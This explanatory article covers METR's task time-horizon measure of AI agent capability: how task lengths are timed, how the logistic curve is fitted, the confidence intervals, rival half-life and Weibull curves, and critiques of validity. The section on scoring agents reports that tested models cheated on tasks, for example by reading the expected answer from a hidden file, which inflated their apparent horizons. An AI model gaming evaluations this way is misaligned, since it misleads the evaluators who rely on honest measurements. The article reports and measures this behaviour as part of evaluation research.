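# Task time horizons as a shared measure of AI progress for evaluators, forecasters and economists

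## What a time horizon is and how it came to be shared

A task time horizon measures what an AI system can do by how long a skilled person would need for the same work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. One of its test tasks is to write a Python script that converts data in JSON, a common text format, to another layout. Whoever does the task must work out the conversion rules from example files showing data before and after. Skilled people need about 56 minutes. If an AI system has a 50% horizon of 56 minutes, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time at tasks of that length, more often at shorter ones and less often at longer ones.

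*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, lists this job among examples that run from three seconds to eight hours. The three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names. The eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a program that tests financial trades on past data so that they run on a graphics processor, with the goal of a thirtyfold speed-up. The paper also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. For the models it covers, this was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. On that pattern, a system with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of ten to fifteen minutes.

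In this literature, an agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, such as running a command, reading the error message and trying something else. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. METR's benchmark consists mostly of jobs to carry out rather than exam questions, and such a collection is usually called a task suite. The original suite had 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer program scored each one.

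A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the agent works or how long it can run before it needs help. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its measurements, explicitly rejects that reading. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. An agent could also run all night and still have a short horizon. The name is easy to misread, even for good journalists. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of Kevin Roose's New York Times article on METR, describes the method correctly, but first presents the aim as finding out how long agents "could work before getting stuck".

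"Half the time" means something between always completing half of all two-hour tasks and having an even chance at each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

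METR counts work as one long task when its parts depend on each other. An example is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do one each. The professionals who set the task lengths have about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task with little context, meaning knowledge of the particular project. METR suggests picturing a new hire or a freelancer.

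### Benchmarks without a common unit

For years, companies showed progress in AI with test scores, such as the percentage of mathematics problems or legal questions a model got right. These scores can distinguish two systems only while both get some questions right and some wrong. Once the best models get nearly everything right, researchers build a harder benchmark. Kwa and colleagues observed that benchmarks were reaching this point faster and faster.

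The replacement then starts a new scale, so the difference between 40% on one test and 70% on another doesn't measure progress. Some benchmark makers also choose questions because the best existing models fail them, so a low first score partly reflects how they picked the questions. HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, were both made this way. Anyone measuring AI progress from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, to the agents of 2025 therefore had to judge intuitively how hard each successive benchmark was.

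Measuring tasks by how long they take people offered a way to compare early and recent models on one scale. The paper estimates a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, which is about 3,300 times as long. The shortest tasks in METR's existing collection took people about a minute, and the oldest models could do almost none of them, so METR had to write 66 tasks that take people less than a minute to measure GPT-2's horizon.

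The unit is also familiar to people outside the field. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that its attraction is being able to express AI capability in interpretable units. But when they re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, they found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

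### Earlier proposals

The idea of measuring AI against human working time is older than METR's paper. Kwa and colleagues credit it to the AI researcher Richard Ngo and point to similar concepts in two 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

Carlsmith's report was about how much computing power it takes to match the human brain. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) was about when AI would transform society, and included a quantitative model in which readers could enter their own estimates. Kwa and colleagues summarise this line of work as relating the computing power needed to train a model to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks an AI would have to master to have transformative effects. Longer horizons meant that training would take more computing power. Task length was thus an assumption used to estimate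 the training requirements of future AI, and nobody had measured it by testing existing systems.

According to a guide by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra's report is more than 200 pages long and few people have probably read it in full, but it has had a major influence on AI safety researchers. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits the report with introducing "time horizons" into common use, but thinks its central forecast of human-level AI around the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

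Ngo's version is much closer to what METR later measured. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed grading systems by a length of time, t, instead of treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a line that a system either has or has not crossed. A "t-AGI" beats most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have only time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at tasks such as recognising objects or answering trivia. The tasks for a one-minute AGI include looking up facts and common-sense reasoning, and those for a one-hour AGI include sitting exams and most white-collar work. A one-day AGI would have to beat people at tasks such as developing an app or reviewing a scientific paper, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or writing an operating system. A one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because longer projects can almost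 always be broken into parts. Ngo judged that the systems of May 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

Ngo's main intuition for why task length matters so much was that staying coherent over a long stretch is very hard, for people too. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can gather less data from it.

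Much of the later debate already appears in the comments under the post. One reader objected that the kind of month-long task matters a great deal. Summarising an enormous book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might both take a person a month, but the reader expected AI to manage the book soon and the sensor perhaps never without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise think. Ngo also defended the framework's comparison of what an AI can do in any amount of time with what a human can do in a limited time. METR limits how long its agents run, but it too counts only the human's time towards the horizon.

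Kwa and colleagues made Ngo's proposal measurable by narrowing it. They used software and research tasks rather than most cognitive tasks. A system had to reach a fixed standard of success, which METR set from human performance, rather than beat most experts. They say explicitly that a one-month horizon on software tasks would not be the same as a one-month AGI.

In March 2025 they reported that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They wrote that if the trend continued and carried over to real software work, within five years AI would be able to automate many tasks that take people a month.

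### Who took up the number

Evaluators such as METR want to know what a given system can do today and whether that is dangerous. Kwa and colleagues open their paper with weapons development and AI that copies itself outside human control, and they note that many leading developers have promised to choose safeguards based on measured capabilities. METR still prioritizes measurements that help assess whether systems are dangerous. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that could speed up AI research.

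Forecasters use time horizons to estimate when AI will reach a given level of capability. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. They did not, and he concluded that progress that year was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. Cotra, who now works at METR, instead found that she had underestimated progress. In January 2026, her middle estimate for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By 5 March, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and her forecast already felt much too conservative. She was right not to take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

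Economists interpret time horizons as amounts of labour. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend to estimate when the horizon would reach a working day (8 hours), week (40 hours), month (167 hours) and year (2,000 hours). It presents these dates as an extrapolation, not as a forecast of when AI will replace software products. Inferring quantity of work from task length is doubtful. The writer Benjamin Todd points out that most valuable work does not consist of well-defined, hour-long tasks, but requires someone to find out what needs doing, agree it with colleagues and see it through over weeks. Todd still reads the trend as a sign that AI may soon take on this kind of work.

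Policymakers often have to decide when to act on a capability before it has arrived. Fox's policy explainer, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of the science on what AI can do and what risks it brings. Deciding early means reasoning about time horizons that no system has yet shown. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) called speculation about the effects of horizons of months or years "fraught". The tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most of the months-long tasks that people do require collaboration.

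By then the chart, which plots each model's horizon against its release date, was known well beyond these professions. Nathan Witkin attacked its methods that same month in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026), but acknowledged its "discourse-shaping power". On 25 February Sky News reported, in a piece carried by Coast FM as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), that the tech world seemed on some days to be preoccupied with the latest update to one graph, and that markets moved on small changes in AI assessments. In the same report, Joel Becker of METR said the group was "increasingly nervous" about the measurements it was publishing. Roose's article followed in April. According to The Star, Wall Street investors were studying the chart as closely as AI researchers were, and optimists cited it as proof that general AI was near, while others took it as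 evidence of approaching catastrophe.

Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, said that people were reading too much into the graph in a number of ways. When METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, it was in the news the same day. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relayed MIT Technology Review's account, which said readers had often misinterpreted the original because its measures were so complex.

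## How a time horizon is calculated

To calculate a time horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, marks each attempt as a success or failure, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Kwa and colleagues set out this procedure in 2025, and METR kept it when it enlarged the task suite for version 1.1 of its measurements.

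### The tasks

Of the original 170 tasks, 97 belong to HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). These tasks take people between one minute and 30 hours, and each comes with written instructions and starting files such as code or data. In one nine-minute task, the person or agent must find and fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation. Kwa and colleagues wanted realistic jobs that a professional with a few years' experience could do, rather than the hardest problems they could find.

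RE-Bench adds seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. In one, a small language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, are in the wrong order, and the expert has to restore as much of the model's performance as possible.

The 66 very short tasks that METR wrote for GPT-2 form a third set, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). Each is a single step that takes up to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these tasks before running any AI on them, so it could not favour questions that particular models found easy or hard. It started with 71 and dropped those that more than one person failed.

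The SWAA tasks mostly take 2 to 15 seconds and the HCAST tasks mostly take more than four minutes, so the suite measures horizons between those lengths poorly.

Many HCAST tasks are variations of one another, such as making crosswords of different sizes. An agent that can make one crossword can probably make another, so ten crossword tasks are less informative than ten unrelated tasks. METR therefore groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of size n a weight of 1/√n. A family of four tasks counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

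### Timing people

METR used more than 800 human baselines, which are timed attempts at a task by a skilled person, totalling 2,529 hours. For HCAST, contractors worked in the same computer environment as the agents and earned bonuses for completing a task and for doing it faster than other contractors. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds.

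A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful baselines. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the geometric mean is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Working times typically include some very slow attempts, which pull up an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean was a better predictor of how well AI models do. According to METR, using ordinary averages would make the task lengths about 25% longer.

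People had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could on each RE-Bench task, so METR counts every one as eight hours long. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks without a baseline, partly from test runs and similar tasks.

Only 286 of the 558 human baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and METR leaves failed attempts out of its task lengths. Kwa and colleagues argue that many of the failures had causes that don't apply to an AI. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and others gave up, perhaps from boredom. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess quickly or quit early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

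Leaving out failures can make a hard task look shorter than it is, because most people fail and only the fastest finish. The bias is probably worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and it makes AI horizons look too short. Treating a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours would, METR says, raise the estimates of task length. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the contractors themselves and got only about an hour and a half, although METR was paying for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because of the way people gave up.

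### Running and scoring the agents

For each task, an agent gets the same instructions and tools as the people who attempted it, and works until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR now does six runs per task, which adds up to about a thousand runs per evaluation.

The next step is to turn every result into a pass or a fail. Many tasks are already scored this way. To pass an HCAST task with a continuous score, the agent has to reach the target that the human contractors were aiming for. To pass a RE-Bench task, it has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

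Using the continuous scores directly would give Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, a 50% horizon of nearly two hours instead of about one. Kwa and colleagues think that would overstate what recent models can do, because averaging a score of 50% is easier than matching human performance half the time.

METR also has to decide how to score cheating, such as finding the expected answer in a hidden file. It uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, has people review them, and counts confirmed cheating as failure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, this rule produced a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting the cheating as success would have raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. The difference was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring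 Rules*, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours under the standard rule, but exceeded the range that METR considers reliable if cheating counted as success.

### Fitting the curve

METR then fits this formula to each agent's passes and fails:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task, and t is the task's length in human time. The agent's 50% horizon is h, and β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It equals one half when x is zero, which happens when t equals h.

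The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, and a larger β makes the odds fall faster. METR uses logistic regression to find the h and β that best match an agent's results. The fit includes a mild penalty on extreme values. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in this penalty that had affected its published horizons.

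The formula resembles those of item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the same set of answers. Kwa and colleagues instead use the time a task takes humans as the measure of its difficulty, so they only have to estimate two numbers per agent, and one agent's horizon doesn't depend on how the others did. This works only to the extent that human time tracks difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts difficulty well on METR's software tasks.

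For example, GPT-5's 50% horizon on the original suite was 137 minutes, and METR gives its 80% horizon as 26 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so 4 = (137/26)^β, which makes β about 0.83. The formula can then be used to predict success at any task length. For an eight-hour task, the odds are (137/480)^0.83, or about 0.35, which is a 26% chance of success. GPT-5 was therefore likely to complete some tasks several times longer than its 50% horizon and to fail at some much shorter ones.

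The smooth curve fits the results fairly well, but it can't reproduce the abrupt drop in success rates between the SWAA tasks, which take less than a minute, and the HCAST tasks, which take longer.

### Error bars and the slope of the trend

The horizon depends on which tasks were selected. METR estimates how much it could vary with a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws task families at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task, and recalculates the horizon. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

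These intervals are wide. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had an estimated 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa wrote for METR that he had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

The trend across models is much more certain. The seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues reported is more exactly 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240 days. The trend is more certain because it draws on many models and because they all take the same test. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. But if every horizon is twice as long as it should be, all the points on a logarithmic scale move up by the same distance, and the slope of the line through them stays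 the same.

METR saw an example of such a shared error when it checked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures. It found seven faulty tasks, with problems such as ambiguous instructions. Removing them raised the model's horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same percentage, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR cautioned that the check was biased towards a higher horizon because it looked for faults only in tasks that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed.

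Shared errors cancel out only if they affect weak and strong models equally. An error in the lengths of long tasks changes the horizons of recent models more than those of old ones, which changes the slope of the trend line. METR says this shouldn't change the long-run doubling time much, because its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. But Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines. If METR's estimates of their lengths are systematically wrong, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

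The bootstrap doesn't detect mistakes in the human times, because it reuses the same times in every round. It also doesn't show how different the tasks are from real work.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate. At 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, GPT-5's horizon would be about 33 seconds of human working time, compared with more than two hours at 50%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, even though some work needs a success rate that high.

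The 33-second figure is an extrapolation into the gap between the SWAA and HCAST tasks, where METR has little data, and it depends heavily on β. Changing GPT-5's 80% horizon from 26 minutes to 25 would lower the figure to 29 seconds. The curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR notes that a model's estimated 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it rarely completes, because the whole curve becomes flatter.

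METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, since a small collection could easily miss the kind of task the agent fails. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The tasks would have to be very short too, which makes them harder to design and time.

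METR nevertheless expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons do. In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons are calculated from the same two-parameter curve. They will grow at about the same rate whenever β stays about the same from model to model, whatever happens at success rates that METR can't measure.

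### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would need. Success then declines like radioactivity, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

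An agent with a 50% horizon of h succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, a quarter of the time at 2h and an eighth of the time at 3h. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The agent's 80% horizon is 0.32h and its 99% horizon is 0.0145h, about one seventieth of h. If horizons double every seven months, agents should reach 99% success at any given task length about four years after they reach 50%.

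The model also suggests why long tasks are hard. If a task is a chain of steps and one unrepaired mistake ruins it, every extra step is another chance to fail. That would explain why an agent that can do a day's work is less likely to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both days.

Ord drew these curves over METR's charts for six agents. The curves fitted some agents better than METR's did and others worse, and did about as well overall with one adjustable number instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the two kinds of curve on mathematical programming puzzles, and also describes METR's as more flexible but needing an extra number for each model.

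The 80% horizons fit the half-life model less well. The model predicts that the 50% horizon should be about three times as long as the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured ratios of four to six. Ord considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of four (59 minutes to 15) close enough, given how noisy the data were. That is reasonable for one AI model, but the whole measured range is above the prediction, and GPT-5's ratio is 5.3.

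Ord claimed only that the failure rate was roughly constant, and cautioned that nobody had yet compared the curves with a formal statistical test and that the result might not hold for other tasks. The human results already fit poorly. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

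In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has a second parameter, k, which describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. METR's own curve fitted the data slightly better still.

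The predictions for GPT-5 depend heavily on the choice of curve. In this table, METR's curve and the Weibull curve both match GPT-5's published 50% and 80% horizons, while the half-life curve is based on only the 50% horizon.

| Prediction for GPT-5 | METR's curve | Half-life curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 26 minutes | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |
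| 99% horizon | 33 seconds | 2 minutes | 17 seconds |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 26% | 9% | 20% |

The disagreement can be much larger at 99%. In Hamilton's fits, the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve was one twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. Ord concluded that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

A falling curve of this kind can appear even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 44% on two-hour tasks and 38% on four-hour tasks. With a single half-life, the success rate would have dropped from 44% to about 20%. The failure rate seems to fall only because nearly all the four-hour tasks that the agent still completes are of the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

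Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as GPT-5's is, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't reveal which. It is also doubtful that a long task begins like a short one. In four experiments, Zhao gave two openly available AI models the same kind of task at two lengths. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions had in common.

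### What a 50% success rate hides

Repeated runs show that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. On about two thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, its runs either all succeeded or all failed. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks, six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them. Across all of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

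A 50% horizon mostly reflects a mix of tasks the agent tends to complete and tasks it tends to fail, rather than an even chance of success on each one. GPT-5's results varied between attempts on a third of tasks. Trying again helps with those, but not with the tasks it always failed. An agent that has completed a task once is fairly likely to complete it again.

A stricter test shows the same thing. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts. On average, this length was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Based on METR's curve, it would be about seven times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard for GPT-5 and each run were independent.

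Different AI models also tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues measured how far each model's success on a task differed from what its horizon predicted, and found that these differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models. Something besides how long a task takes people therefore affects how hard it is for many models.

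## Whether human time measures difficulty for an AI

METR's formula measures a task's difficulty only by how long it takes people, so it assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. An unclear instruction or an unfamiliar tool can also make a task hard for an AI, but the formula accounts for this only if it slows people down too. The formula also assumes that making a task ten times longer always cuts an agent's odds of success by the same factor, whether the increase is from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to 5 hours. People who apply a time horizon to work in general also assume that all kinds of work fit on one scale, so that a two-hour legal task is about as hard for an AI as two hours of debugging.

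A measurement has construct validity if it captures the property people take it to measure. Nguyen and Fithian ask whether the tasks represent real ones, whether one number per task and one per AI are enough to predict success, and whether human time has a clear meaning and METR measured it well. They assume the answer to each question is yes, then test whether human time predicts difficulty and whether it does so evenly.

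An error can affect the level of the horizons, the trend, or both. An error in the trend can shift forecasts much more than an error in the level. Starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues calculate that a one-month horizon would arrive 4.8 years after o1. It would arrive 0.6 years later if every horizon were really half as long, and 4.8 years later if horizons took twice as long to double. The level matters more to someone deciding what to give an agent today.

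### Difficulty rises unevenly with length

In the 2025 paper, human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. But the tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions that take a few seconds to programming work that takes many hours, and across a range that wide, even a rough measure of difficulty could account for much of the variation.

Nguyen and Fithian looked more closely by estimating each task's difficulty from the AI results themselves. They used item response theory, the test designers' method of estimating difficulty and ability together:

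log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ

Here p is the chance of success, α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is a constant that all the AIs share. Nguyen and Fithian then fitted a curve for how difficulty depends on human time, while allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. METR's formula makes this curve a straight line on a logarithmic time scale. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve built from short pieces. It could be steep in some places and flat in others, but they did not let it fall.

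The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, hid one group at a time, and predicted its results. Their model did better than a straight line on all 12 scores they calculated. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those AIs' new horizons fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the two approaches gave nearly the same horizons.

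The same proportional increase in time horizon therefore does not always reflect the same gain in ability. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and o1's was 39 minutes, so the best models crossed most of the flat stretch between these two releases. The doublings in that stretch required less improvement than the same number of doublings at longer lengths.

The way METR timed people may explain part of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human baselines and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If one task takes people three times as long as another mainly because its instructions are longer, it may be no harder for an AI. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

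METR had already said in its January note on limitations that splines were a better choice in principle, but that it wanted a method people could easily understand and had too few tasks to estimate more parameters. When it later tried a separate spline for each model, the predictions didn't improve. Nguyen and Fithian used one curve for all the models, which leaves far fewer parameters to estimate.

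Nguyen and Fithian's result changes the level of some horizons and the meaning of a doubling, but they don't dispute the exponential trend. They also found that their ability scores, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good record of ability on its software tasks even where its labels in minutes are misleading. They warn that the curve could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those METR has now, and that a straight-line fit wouldn't reveal the change.

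Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a broader objection. Saying that AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI capability, and that test results may show which model is better but not how much better. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores don't solve this problem, because they too depend on a particular set of tasks. But the objection doesn't rule out the narrower claim that the length of the software tasks that the best models complete half the time has grown exponentially.

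Agents also fail some tasks that should be very easy for them, and these failures can raise the estimated 50% horizon. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could drop more steeply without the easy failures. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

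The other curves that Barry considered reasonable changed the model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by about 2. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted an item response model and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were off by a factor of ten, but thought METR had got the main story right.

### Whose time counts

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters using five problems that METR's staff had to fix in their own code. They compared the code's maintainers with outside contractors and with agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as they would a colleague's work.

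The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's submission still needed changes. The simplest problem for a maintainer, adding comments to ten files, took less than five minutes. It took a contractor 93 minutes, and the agents failed it in all of about 30 attempts.

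The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but not with the maintainers'. An agent with a half-hour horizon should usually manage a five-minute task, but its failure on a 93-minute one is unsurprising. Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons may correspond better to the work of someone with little context than to the work of an experienced insider. If contractors generally took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a two-hour horizon would equal 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time.

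This experiment is a small basis for such an important conversion, because it covers one project and only four of the problems have contractor times. The contractors and agents also struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, and one asked what bootstrapping was. The agents knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. A contractor's time may therefore predict whether an agent succeeds without measuring what makes the task hard for the agent.

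If insiders were always faster by the same factor, using their times would shorten every horizon without changing the trend. But Kwa and colleagues found signs that the factor depends on the length of the task. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real repairs to well-known open-source software. Its makers estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four repairs estimated at less than 15 minutes. The geometric mean was 33 minutes, over eight times the roughly 4 minutes METR used for this category. On two repairs estimated at one to four hours, the contractors averaged about 2.2 hours, close to the estimate of two.

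The choice of whose time to count can change the trend in horizons as well as their length. Familiarity with the code seems to save a large share of the time on short repairs but little on long ones. Using the benchmark's own estimates therefore shortens the horizons of weak models much more than those of strong ones, which makes progress look faster. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the time estimates are one possible reason for the difference.

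METR recognises that using its contractors' times is a choice. In its note on limitations, it says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster, and that applying one convention consistently mattered most.

### Errors in the human times

METR's task lengths are also imprecise. Barry compared different people's times on the same tasks and estimated for METR that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about three of the task's true length. The factor was four for tasks whose length a researcher had estimated.

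Random errors of this size make the best models' 50% horizons too long, because the tasks that appear longest are probably those whose lengths METR has overestimated, just as the highest exam scores tend to include some lucky ones. To estimate the effect, Barry added further random errors to the task lengths, watched how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no errors. The result suggested that the best models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, but Barry couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. A simpler check, counting every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, shortened recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

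In a post from 29 November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation and included failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and allowing for uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

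These results support METR's long-standing reply that errors in timing affect the level much more than the trend. They also show that the level is less certain than the published intervals suggest.

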